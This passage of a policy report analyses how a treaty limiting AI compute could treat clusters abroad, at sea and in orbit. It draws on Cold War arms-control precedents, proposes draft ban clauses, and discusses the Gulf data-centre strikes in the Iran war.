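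The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make such checks compulsory for exported chips. It was introduced in the House in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee vote was 42 to 0, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days from enactment to require location verification, according to Legis1. In mid-July the bill was still pending, and a news report that Senator Banks's office posted in *Tech* (2026) said it might be included in the Senate's annual defence bill, though much about that was undecided.

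The Chip Security Act may not require location checks based on signal timing. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would have accepted two alternatives to a landmark server: periodic on-site audits, or a certificate from an American company that it still controlled its chips. A certificate from Microsoft might satisfy the Commerce Department, but it would mean little to China. Landmarks that Nvidia runs and keys that Nvidia issues would have the same problem. Under a treaty, the other side would want its own landmarks and some way to check that each key belonged to a real chip.

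Hosts and buyers may also distrust the checks. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and mentioned American calls for location tracking. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill of the same name, argues that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. This should reassure a government in the Gulf, but it also means that a chip found in the wrong country would keep working.

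### Who is using the chips, and for what

A chip near Osaka sends the same reply whether Tencent or a Japanese hospital is renting it, so inspectors must check the operator's contracts, payments and login records to identify the tenant.

Inspectors can test those records for gaps. The 50,000 chips outside Lisbon provide 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator billed its tenants for 30 million and logged 2 million as idle, 4 million would be missing, equivalent to about 5,600 chips running day and night. This would catch a tenant that the operator had left out, but not one that rented through a front company, because every hour would appear under the front company's name. Inspectors would then need that company's records too, and it might be in a country that had not agreed to inspections.

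Even an accurate list of tenants does not show what they are doing. An operator could often distinguish training from serving users by network traffic and power readings, without seeing the data. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results and their power use tends to rise and fall together, while a cluster that answers users' questions handles many small, separate jobs.

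Training is becoming harder to distinguish from serving users, because developers now do much of it by having a model attempt problems and rewarding its good answers. Producing the attempts is the same kind of work as serving users. A tenant could spread the attempts over several sites and make the final adjustments to the model at only one, so an inspector at any of the others might see what looked like an ordinary chatbot service.

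A stronger check is to repeat part of the work. Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The developer keeps a record of its training run, including copies of the model saved at regular intervals, and chips occasionally save evidence of the weights they hold. Inspectors choose some stretches of the run, repeat them and see whether they get nearly the same result.

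If the developer divides a run into 1,000 stretches and has falsified 5% of them, repeating 60 chosen at random would catch at least one false stretch about 95% of the time and use 6% of the original computing. For a run on all 50,000 chips near Lisbon, inspectors would need about 3,000 similar chips for as long as the run had lasted, in a place that both governments trusted. The Japanese tenant would have to let its model and training data go there.

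Checking work by repeating it is awkward because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines. *DiFR* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, addresses this problem for trained models. The researchers fixed the random choices a model makes when it writes, ran the same request through a trusted copy, and measured how far the two outputs differed. About 300 tokens, or pieces of words, were enough to distinguish the full model almost perfectly from a version compressed to use less computing. An inspector could use this method to check that a cluster was serving the model its tenant had declared, but would need a copy of that model and would miss any work the tenant had not logged.

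*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, is the fullest recent survey and describes six largely independent ways to verify how states use large numbers of AI chips. One relies on security features in the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues think the combination could eventually work, but that much of the technology still has to be built or tested against a determined cheat. States would be taking a considerable risk if they signed a treaty that needed it soon.

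Whistleblowers can report violations without new hardware. The US Senate unanimously passed a bill in May 2026 to encourage them to report chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). An engineer at the Lisbon site would probably know if an unidentified customer had taken over half the building. But reporting it to a foreign government could breach the engineer's employment contract and perhaps Portuguese trade secret law. INF inspectors had diplomatic immunity, but an engineer would have only the protection Portugal chose to give, so the host agreement would also need a clause protecting whistleblowers.

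## Data centres at sea and in orbit

A treaty that limited AI compute in third countries would not cover a cluster on a ship in mid-ocean or on a satellite, because neither is in any country. Nuclear negotiators faced the same gap and closed it with separate bans on launchers on the seabed and on nuclear weapons in orbit.

### Why the treaties needed separate clauses

SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), defined ICBM launchers as land-based and submarine missile launchers as those installed on submarines. A launcher fixed to the ocean floor fitted neither definition, so it would not have counted towards either side's total, and the freeze on new ICBM silos would not have covered it. Article IX(1) therefore banned seabed launchers, whether fixed or mobile. It also banned ballistic missiles with a range above 600 kilometres on surface ships, and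 systems for putting nuclear weapons into orbit.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids its parties to place nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids them to fix such weapons to the ocean floor. But the Seabed Treaty exempts a coastal state within 12 nautical miles of its own shore, so the United States could lawfully have placed a nuclear missile silo on the seabed off the coast of Maine. SALT II later removed that exemption for the two superpowers, added the beds of lakes and rivers, and banned development and testing as well as deployment. Article V(18) of START I repeated these bans in 1991 and extended them to production and to launchers tethered to the bottom. It was the first version with legal force, since SALT II never took effect.

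The orbital clause dealt with a weapon that already existed. In the 1960s the Soviet Union had built a missile that entered a low orbit and came down before completing it, so it could approach the United States from the south, away from most of the warning radars. The United States had not treated tests of the missile, which were flown without a warhead, as a breach of the Outer Space Treaty. SALT II banned the missile. Of the 18 launchers for it at the Tyura-Tam test range, the Soviet Union would have had to destroy 12 within eight months and could have converted the other six to test other missiles. The limits did not cover rockets for ordinary spacecraft, but neither side could convert the launchers for those rockets into ICBM launchers.

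These clauses went further than START I's ban on foreign basing. A country's coastal waters are part of its national territory, so the basing ban alone would have allowed a silo off Maine. A basing ban also applies only once a weapon is in place, after its owner has paid for it and tested it.

### Satellites launched and satellites planned

Nearly all orbital AI compute is still only planned. NewSpace Index's *Space Data Center Constellations* (2026) counted 13 satellites launched by 31 July 2026, against plans for more than 1.2 million. The table shows the largest planned American constellations and the Chinese constellation with the most satellites launched.

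| Venture | Country | Launched by 31 July 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Starmind) | US | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Orbital | US | 0 | 100,000 |
| Starcloud | US | 1 | 88,000 |
| Blue Origin (Project Sunrise) | US | 0 | 51,600 |
| Cowboy Space (Stampede) | US | 0 | 20,000 |
| ADA Space (Three-Body) | China | 12 | 2,800 |

Starcloud's satellite weighs 60 kilograms and carries a single H100. The company used the satellite to train the first AI model in space in December 2025, according to The Space Review's *Space race or space divide*. At 400 trillion useful operations a second, that chip would take about 80 years to reach MIRI's proposed training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

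ADA Space's 12 satellites have run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Chinese reports put their combined speed at 5 quadrillion operations a second, which two or three H100s could probably match. All 13 satellites together have less computing power than the 16 H100s that MIRI would let anyone keep undeclared. The Chinese project still matters to a treaty because it is part of a wider military and intelligence strategy, according to NSDPI (2026), a national security institute at the University of Virginia. Beijing might resist inspection of those satellites more than inspection of a commercial data centre.

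SpaceX has by far the largest plan and the only American licence to date. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates satellites' use of radio frequencies, approved up to a million satellites on 25 November 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* that SpaceX must launch one by November 2033, a tenth by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The first deadline commits SpaceX to little. An analyst quoted by S&P Global warned in July that companies file for far more satellites than they launch.

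Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects at most a pilot fleet of orbital data centres. SpaceX says its goal of adding 100 gigawatts of orbital compute a year would take thousands of launches annually, but American regulators have cleared about 145 a year for Starship, the rocket the plan depends on. Canales used to work at Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but the launch figures are hard to dispute.

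### How far orbit is from training a large model

Training a leading model would take far fewer than a million satellites. SpaceX's *Starmind* lists the company's first design, AI1, at an average of 120 kilowatts for computing and a peak of 150. The technology site TechSpot describes each satellite as roughly equivalent to one Nvidia GB300 server rack, which does the work of about 160 H100s. Matching the cluster of 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would therefore take between 600 and 750 satellites.

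By SpaceX's figures, each satellite would weigh a little over two tonnes. About ten Starships carrying 150 tonnes each could lift the whole fleet if weight were the only constraint. Once Starship flies regularly, launch capacity would not prevent a fleet of this size, though it may well rule out a million satellites.

The connections between satellites are a bigger obstacle. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) puts today's laser links at 1 to 100 gigabits a second over thousands of kilometres, orders of magnitude too slow for the constant exchange of results in a large training run. Google has designed a tight formation of 81 satellites in which each link might reach 1,000 to 2,000 gigabits a second, but nobody has flown such a formation. Broken chips are another problem, because no technician can replace them. At the failure rate Meta recorded in one of its clusters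 on the ground, about 9% a year, a satellite would lose 38% of its computing power in five years.

Forethought concludes that data centres in orbit are better suited to running finished models than to training them. But satellites could still help with training by generating the practice attempts that much of it now relies on, while a cluster on the ground updated the model.

Forethought doubts that orbit will hold a meaningful share of the world's compute before 2030. In its slow scenario, about 4 gigawatts are launched during 2031, while in its fast one, up to 100 gigawatts are running by the end of 2030. That range is too wide to be much help in deciding how strict a treaty should be. Meanwhile, SpaceX says it could start deploying thousands of satellites in late 2027 at the earliest, and on 1 December 2026 Nvidia unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform redesigned for space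 with SpaceX, as Jewett (2026) reports in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*.

### Data centres on and under the water

Floating data centres face none of these engineering problems, and a single ship could hold a large cluster. Those built at sea so far are small. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed tank on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 and later dropped the idea. Nautilus, an American company, has operated a data centre of about 7 megawatts on a barge in the port of Stockton, California, since 2021. In October 2025 a Chinese company finished the first phase of an underwater data centre off Shanghai, which it planned to expand to 24 megawatts.

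Planned floating data centres are larger. In July 2025 the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and Kinetics, a sister company of the Turkish power-ship operator Karpowership, announced plans to convert a ship into a data centre of 20 to 73 megawatts, to open in 2027. That October, Samsung agreed with OpenAI to study floating data centres. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, 73 megawatts could run about 52,000 H100s, which would reach MIRI's limit in about 13 hours.

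All the working sites were in ports or close to shore, on some state's territory, so a treaty could treat them like buildings. A ship in mid-ocean would be much harder to run. If it generated 73 megawatts from fuel oil, it would burn roughly 350 tonnes a day, and tankers would have to refuel it regularly. It would also have to send its results by satellite or lay its own cable.

### Registries, flags and coastal waters

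Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registered a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its private companies do in space and obliges it to authorise and supervise them. General international law has no equivalent rule for what companies do on land. In principle, it is therefore easier to say which state is responsible for an AI1 satellite than for the Abu Dhabi campus.

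American law does not yet meet that obligation. Shi and Christensen (2026), in *To ODC or not to ODC*, note that the FCC's process centres on radio interference, although these constellations would send most of their data by laser. They also describe a long-running gap in the regulation of new kinds of space activity, which the Commerce Department has proposed to fill with a voluntary certificate. It is unclear which American agency, if any, would now ask SpaceX what its satellites were computing.

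A developer might register its satellites in a state that required even less of it. Small states already sponsor large constellations. In 2021 Rwanda filed with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, for more than 300,000 satellites planned by an American entrepreneur. But registering a satellite is harder than reflagging a ship, because the Registration Convention of 1975 reserves registration for a "launching state", meaning one that launches the satellite, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. If a Rwandan company bought a launch from Texas, Rwanda and the United States could both qualify and would have to agree on which one registered the satellite.

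The owner could still sell the satellite after launch to a company in a state outside the treaty. To address this, a treaty could require the launching state to count the satellite until another party accepted it in writing. A sale would not release the United States from that duty, since it would always remain a launching state. CircleID, a website on internet policy, notes that states hosting the ground stations also have some authority, so parties could also refuse to connect undeclared satellites.

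Ships are easier to move from one state's jurisdiction to another's. On the high seas, the country that registered a ship, its flag state, has almost exclusive jurisdiction over it. The law of the sea calls for a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but states enforce this so loosely that Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's shipping tonnage, most of it owned elsewhere. If one of them joined a compute treaty, a shipowner could re-register in a country that had not joined.

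Closer to land, the coastal state has exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands and commercial installations in its economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Portugal could therefore regulate a computing platform fixed to the seabed 100 kilometres off Lisbon. If a ship full of chips anchored at the same spot, its owner would argue that it was a ship exercising its freedom of navigation, not an installation. A treaty could settle this with a time limit, for instance by treating any vessel that ran a cluster in one area for more than 30 days as an installation.

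European governments dealt with a similar evasion in the 1960s, when ships anchored just outside British waters broadcast pop music without a licence. In a 1965 agreement, they committed to punishing anyone within their jurisdiction who supplied the ships, worked on them or bought advertising, and most of the stations off Britain closed when the British law took effect in 1967. The same approach would hurt a floating data centre that rented out computing time. It would have less effect on a developer training its own model on board, which would have no customers to lose but would still need fuel.

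### A ban compared with counting by registry

A ban like SALT II's would make a single large computing satellite a violation, so nobody would have to add up totals. Telescopes and radars can easily track a craft with a 70-metre wingspan, but it is harder to tell what the craft is for, since every satellite carries some computers. By Forethought's figures, the solar arrays on SpaceX's next communications satellite, Starlink V3, can produce about 50 kilowatts. A ban on satellites above 60 kilowatts would cover AI1, but a craft that looked like a Starlink could have enough power for about 35 H100s. Inspectors would have to look inside satellites before launch to rule that out. START I offers a precedent, since it let each side permanently post monitors outside some of the other's missile plants. SpaceX plans to build its AI satellites at one factory, in Bastrop, Texas.

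The seabed ban required the superpowers to give up almost nothing, because neither had launchers there. A ban on orbital compute would affect little existing hardware but would end many plans, mainly in the United States, where five of the six ventures in the table are based. SpaceX made Starmind a central part of its share offering in 2026. The US government would presumably resist such a ban, much as it resisted giving up its bases in Europe.

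Counting satellites towards the total of the state that registered them would let the projects go ahead. Seven hundred AI1 satellites at 120 kilowatts each would add 84 megawatts to the American total. States report only a satellite's orbit, launch details and general function to the UN's register, so the parties would also have to report its power and chips, and let inspectors check both before launch. A satellite is in one respect easier to verify than a building, because nobody is likely to add chips to it in orbit. One inspection would therefore set an upper limit on its chips for its whole life, whereas the owner of a data centre in Abu Dhabi could add more a week after the inspectors left. Finding out who was using the satellite, and for what, would still depend on the operator's records.

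This method works badly for ships, because owners can change flags and crews can add chips in any port. A ban on large clusters outside coastal waters would be simpler, and states would give up little by agreeing to it while nobody is known to have built one, but it would still need inspectors on board. In 2004 the United States made agreements with Liberia and Panama that let it board their ships if it suspects the ships are carrying weapons of mass destruction. Liberia is presumed to consent if it does not answer a request within two hours. Parties to a compute treaty could seek the same terms from the large registries. Ships from a registry that refused could stay at sea, but the parties could deny them fuel and entry to their ports.

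## Should a treaty ban, cap or only count AI compute abroad?

A treaty limiting AI compute could ban its parties from holding any abroad, cap the share they hold abroad, or let their companies build anywhere but count every cluster towards some state's total. Counting seems the best general rule. A ban is easier to defend if it covers only large clusters in countries that refuse inspection.

### One cluster under three designs

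Stargate UAE is a useful test case. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. It puts the first two buildings at 253,000 H100-equivalents, well above the roughly 140,000 that Humain's power figures imply. It projects that the cluster will reach 1 gigawatt and about 2 million H100-equivalents by early 2028.

| | Ban | Cap on the share abroad | Free siting with attribution |
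|---|---|---|---|
| A party's promise | Its companies hold no large clusters abroad | Its compute abroad stays below 10% of its total | Its total stays below a ceiling, wherever the compute stands |
| What others must check | Who owns, runs and rents clusters abroad | The same, plus the party's total | Which state counts each cluster |
| Stargate UAE in 2028 | OpenAI has to leave | Lawful, but uses over half of the present American allowance | Lawful, and counts towards an Emirati or American total |
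| Easiest evasion | Renting through a front company | Renting through a front company | Assigning clusters to a state with no cap |

If a party has an amount H of compute at home and may hold a share s of its total abroad, it can have at most sH/(1 − s) abroad. The United States hosts about 32 million H100-equivalents (72% of 44 million), so a cap of 10% of each party's total would allow it about 3.5 million abroad. China hosts about 4.4 million and would be allowed about 0.5 million. China would be very unlikely to accept a rule that allowed the United States seven times as much compute abroad.

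A share cap also rewards building at home. If the United States doubled its domestic compute, the amount it could base abroad would double too, so the parties would need a limit on totals as well. The American agreement with the Emirates would have a similar flaw as a model for a treaty. In May 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said the Emirates would fund American AI infrastructure "at least as large and powerful as that in the UAE", according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). Building 5 gigawatts in the Emirates would therefore bring at least 5 more in the United States, which might reassure Washington about its balance with the Emirates but would not reassure Beijing.

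Under free siting, the Emirates would count the cluster against their own cap if they joined the treaty and accepted inspection. Otherwise, the United States would count whatever OpenAI rented. The parties would need to know who was renting the compute, but no cluster would have to close just because it was abroad.

### Drafting the ban

START I needed only one sentence for its basing ban, plus agreed statements for the exceptions. A compute treaty would have to say more in the text itself, starting with the duty to control private companies:

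> 1. Each Party shall ensure that neither it nor any company headquartered on its territory bases AI compute outside its national territory.

If a treaty banned basing but defined it as owning the chips, INF Tech could keep using the cluster in Jakarta, because Indosat owns it. The dispute over Holy Loch suggests a better test: whether a site keeps support ready for the next visit. A rented cluster would meet that test if the tenant had reserved capacity and left its model weights and training data there between jobs. A student in Shanghai who rents eight foreign chips for an evening would not meet it.

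A tenant could avoid that test with a series of short contracts, so the parties would also need a numerical limit. This limit should be set in chips multiplied by days, because a time limit alone would not work. A bomber that spends 29 days in England flies home with the same bombs, but a developer that rents 100,000 H100s for 29 days can take home a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. One H100 running for a day (an H100-day) performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 400 trillion useful operations a second.

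> 2. A company bases AI compute abroad if the chips it owns, operates or rents there provide more than 300,000 H100-days of computing in any 90-day period. Smaller amounts are temporary use, but the company's home state shall notify the other Parties before the total passes 30,000 H100-days.

The notice threshold equals the output of 1,000 H100s running for 30 days, or roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft would allow for a training run. The higher threshold equals that of about 3,300 H100s running for the full 90 days. INF Tech's cluster would pass it in about 60 days, and Tencent's cluster near Osaka in about nine days. A company that stayed just below the higher threshold all year could still perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly an eighth of a 100-day run on 100,000 H100s.

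START I has a small precedent for combining numbers and time. The Federation of American Scientists reprints a rule for Davis-Monthan, the Arizona air base where the United States scrapped bombers. If more than five aircraft had waited there for over seven days without work starting on them, Soviet inspectors gained the right to further inspections. But START I's notice for bombers abroad could come up to 48 hours late, which would be too slow for compute, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass the notice threshold in about seven hours.

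The totals would have to cover all foreign sites and all companies under the same parent, so that renewing a contract every week would make no difference.

The clause would also cover cloud companies that serve local customers. Microsoft's first chips in the Emirates, equivalent to about 7,000 H100s, would exceed the higher threshold in six weeks. AI hardware run by American companies in many other countries would exceed it too, and few governments would want to lose that service. Exempting clusters with only local customers would solve this, but inspectors would then have to identify the customers, which a ban was supposed to make unnecessary.

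START I let both sides disperse their forces in a crisis. They set no limit on how often, but agreed that it would be rare. Companies might need similar freedom after an attack or a power failure:

> 3. In an emergency, a company may move work abroad for up to 60 days if its home state notifies the other Parties within 48 hours. The company may not use this right to train models.

Excluding training matters because a hospital that depends on a running model may need it within minutes, while a training run can wait.

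Existing sites are the hardest drafting problem. If the treaty copied START I's exemption for existing "patterns of cooperation, including obligations", the Emirates could claim the whole 5-gigawatt campus, 25 times what they had built by December 2026. A narrower version would protect only working equipment:

> 4. Clause 1 does not apply to sites listed in the annex, up to the computing power installed there on the date of signature.

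The exemption has to be measured in computing power. Epoch AI projects that the 800 megawatts due after the first two buildings would provide about 75% more computing per megawatt than the first 200. If the exemption were measured in megawatts, the owner could gain that much by replacing the chips. Companies would still have a reason to fill their data halls with chips before the signing, so the parties might choose an earlier cutoff date, such as the day they announced the talks.

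Selling chips to a host is a transfer in the ordinary sense, but START I's ban on transfers would be too broad for them. Nobody had a civilian use for a Trident missile, whereas banks and universities buy AI chips. Banning every sale to a non-party would turn a rule about bases into an embargo on most of the world. If the parties allowed every sale, Nvidia could sell chips to G42 for OpenAI to rent back. Clause 2 would already forbid a large rental of that kind, but a further clause could stop the chips from leaving:

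> 5. No Party shall permit the sale of AI chips to a buyer in a country outside the treaty if a company from any Party will base them there.

This would let a host buy chips for its own use. The parties could make those sales conditional on declaration and inspection. They would also have to decide whether sending a trained model abroad counts as a transfer, as an agreed statement to the ABM Treaty did for blueprints.

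### Simpler counting, evasion and seizure

Advocates of a ban can argue that it would make counting simpler, because inspectors would only have to look for a party's compute within its own borders. But this would work only if companies obeyed the ban, and checking that would mean finding out who owned, ran and rented the large clusters in third countries. A photograph of a Soviet missile silo in Cuba would have been enough to show a violation, but for a data hall in Johor, inspectors would also need to see the contracts.

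The ban would still make some calculations unnecessary, as New START's rule on spare missiles did, because one proven contract above the threshold would establish a violation.

A ban might also make a limit on total compute harder to evade, since any large cluster abroad with links to a party would be suspect from the start. But a company ordered to leave would probably not scrap its hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE cost $7.6 billion, so a departing owner would want to sell to a local company, and a determined tenant could rent again through an intermediary. The treaty would also have driven out American operators, which have to answer questions from the US government. Both a ban and a system of counting would be much harder to evade if chip exporters refused to supply hosts that rejected inspection.

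The argument about seizure is stronger, though it depends on who owns the chips. A host could take over a foreign company's cluster during a dispute, or a rival could threaten the host's trade until it closed the site. Hosts do respond to pressure. The Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China in return for American technology, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If the first two buildings of Stargate UAE were fully equipped, whoever controlled them could complete a training run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 40 days.

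A ban would remove that risk for Microsoft's chips. At Stargate UAE, G42 probably owns the chips already, so the Emirates would not have to seize them from an American company. A ban would make OpenAI leave, but the chips could stay.

### Data centres in the war with Iran

The last argument for a ban is that foreign compute can draw its host into another country's war. On 1 March 2026, as the United States and Israel began their war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud business, AWS. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reported that drones hit two sites in the Emirates directly and that another landed near a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. AWS's fences, guards and cameras were meant to stop intruders rather than drones.

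The attack took two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The article says the Uptime Institute, which assesses data centres, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size. *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the strikes disrupted banking and payments.

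Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they attacked Amazon for supporting the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Fortune (2026) noted that Pentagon networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. It also cited reports that American forces had used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence and target identification during the strikes on Iran. This helps explain the Guards' reason but does not show that any of the military work ran in the damaged buildings.

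In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that included a map of the site. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

Fighting resumed in July. Arab News' *Iran attacks Qatar, Bahrain and UAE after fresh US strikes over Hormuz* (2026) reported that Iran attacked the three countries on 12 July, within hours of new American airstrikes. On 21 July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported no independent confirmation. Amazon's region there had already been offline for months, so the continued outage could not show whether the claim was true.

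In mid-September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones. Its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. Haranas reports that most customers had resumed operations in other regions and AWS was replacing the damaged equipment.

Companies gave mixed signals about their plans. In September OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the Abu Dhabi project, according to ПРАЙМ's *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026), a Russian newswire's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article. OpenAI told Reuters the same month that it was making "good progress". On 2 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi. The main one is for the state oil company to use OpenAI's software, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026),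 so it is weak evidence of a commitment to the data centre. Nvidia said its plans for the region had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*), but it has a commercial interest in saying so because it wants to sell chips there.

The Emirates kept building but began to change the design. Officials were spreading the later sites across the country and considering underground halls, as well as mountain sites for the most sensitive data. The redesign also includes interceptors and jamming equipment against drones and missiles. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan. The danger remained in early December, when talks between the United States and Iran were deadlocked, according to Nandkeolyar, Pavithran and colleagues (2026), in *Middle East War*.

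These events only partly support the argument for a ban. Because the Gulf states host American forces, Iran would very likely have fired at them even if they had no data centres. The data centres that Iran hit in March also ran storage, databases and other ordinary cloud services, so a ban limited to large AI clusters might not have covered them.

Iranian drones could reach Bahrain but not Virginia. A weaker enemy that wants to damage American computing will attack where it can, and the host will suffer the damage. A ban would remove some of those targets. The parties could reduce the risk more easily by keeping military work out of clusters in third countries and refusing to license chips for sites beside air bases, although an attacker might not believe assurances that the clusters did no military work. Soliman (2026), in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*, opposed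 the more drastic remedy of moving AI work out of the Gulf.

Protecting data centers against drones can also make them harder to inspect. Satellites can measure halls and cooling units in the open desert, but not inside a mountain. START I dealt with a smaller version of this problem near three Soviet submarine bases, where the Soviet Union promised to keep certain underground structures inaccessible to any vessel. A compute treaty could allow buried sites if the host declared them and let inspectors in.

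### What a ban would cost

Host governments want compute for their own use. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents the project as the first in a programme to help governments build "sovereign AI capability". Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the completed cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Under a ban, many of these users would depend on clusters in the United States or China, whose governments could cut them off. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised its members' right to peaceful nuclear energy, but a ban agreed between Washington and Beijing would offer hosts nothing similar unless the two also guaranteed access.

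Under the draft above, host countries would still be free to buy chips and run them, as defenders of a ban could point out. But many countries have no company able to run a large cluster without foreign help.

A ban would also increase demand for power in the United States. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar plan to build 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI capacity, according to the Middle East Institute. If American companies would have used half of it, they would have to find 4 to 5 gigawatts at home instead. Other allied countries can't always host that capacity. In April 2026 OpenAI paused its British data center project, citing energy costs and regulation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

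Whether this counts against a ban depends on the treaty's purpose. Governments that wanted to slow AI development might welcome a shortage of power. If they only wanted to know how much compute their rivals had, they could learn this from declarations and inspections without causing a shortage.

A ban would also barely change what either side could train. If OpenAI moved a gigawatt of compute from Abu Dhabi to Texas, it could train the same models there. Unlike a missile submarine, a cluster gains nothing from being close to a rival. Its distance from a developer in California hardly matters either, because a signal takes about 60 milliseconds to travel 12,000 kilometres through optical fibre, and a training run lasts months.

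Countries outside the treaty could undo much of its effect, since their companies could take over any site that American companies left. Withholding chips is a powerful threat while most of the best ones come from Nvidia, but it will weaken as Chinese chips improve, unless China has joined the treaty and enforces the same rule.

The two main parties would face unequal losses. The United States would give up cloud businesses in dozens of countries, while China would mostly give up rented access to Nvidia chips, which the American rule of November 2026 already threatens. China might object too, because a treaty would make permanent a restriction that a later American president could otherwise lift.

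### Where the missile comparison fails

The governments that negotiated START I could order their own forces to move a launcher. A government that wanted to move privately owned AI chips would have to legally compel firms that have shareholders, creditors and foreign customers. START I also covered few enough launchers to list individually, which would be much harder with tens of millions of chips.

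A missile silo has only one purpose, so a government could close a foreign missile base without disrupting civilian services such as banking. Closing an AI cluster could disrupt such services, because the same cluster may train a dangerous model one month and serve a hospital the next. A treaty could ban only the dangerous training, but inspectors would then have to check what the machines are used for as well as the machines themselves.

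The biggest difference is that a trained model can be moved from the place where its developer made it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can send abroad in about 13 minutes. Once the Soviet Union had taken its missiles out of Cuba in 1962, it could no longer fire them from there, but if inspectors closed an illegal cluster in Jakarta after the training run, the tenant would still have the model and could run it anywhere. This is why the draft ban requires advance notice. An attack on a data centre is also a less certain remedy than an attack on a silo, because a developer with copies elsewhere can resume work, as most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf did.

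The comparison works better before a cluster opens, when it is still a large building site and its chips have yet to arrive from a few suppliers. Epoch AI says land was cleared for the first two buildings of Stargate UAE in June 2025, and it expected the buildings to be operational in December 2026. Eighteen months is long enough for a rival to notice the site, ask who will use it and demand inspections before the chips arrive.
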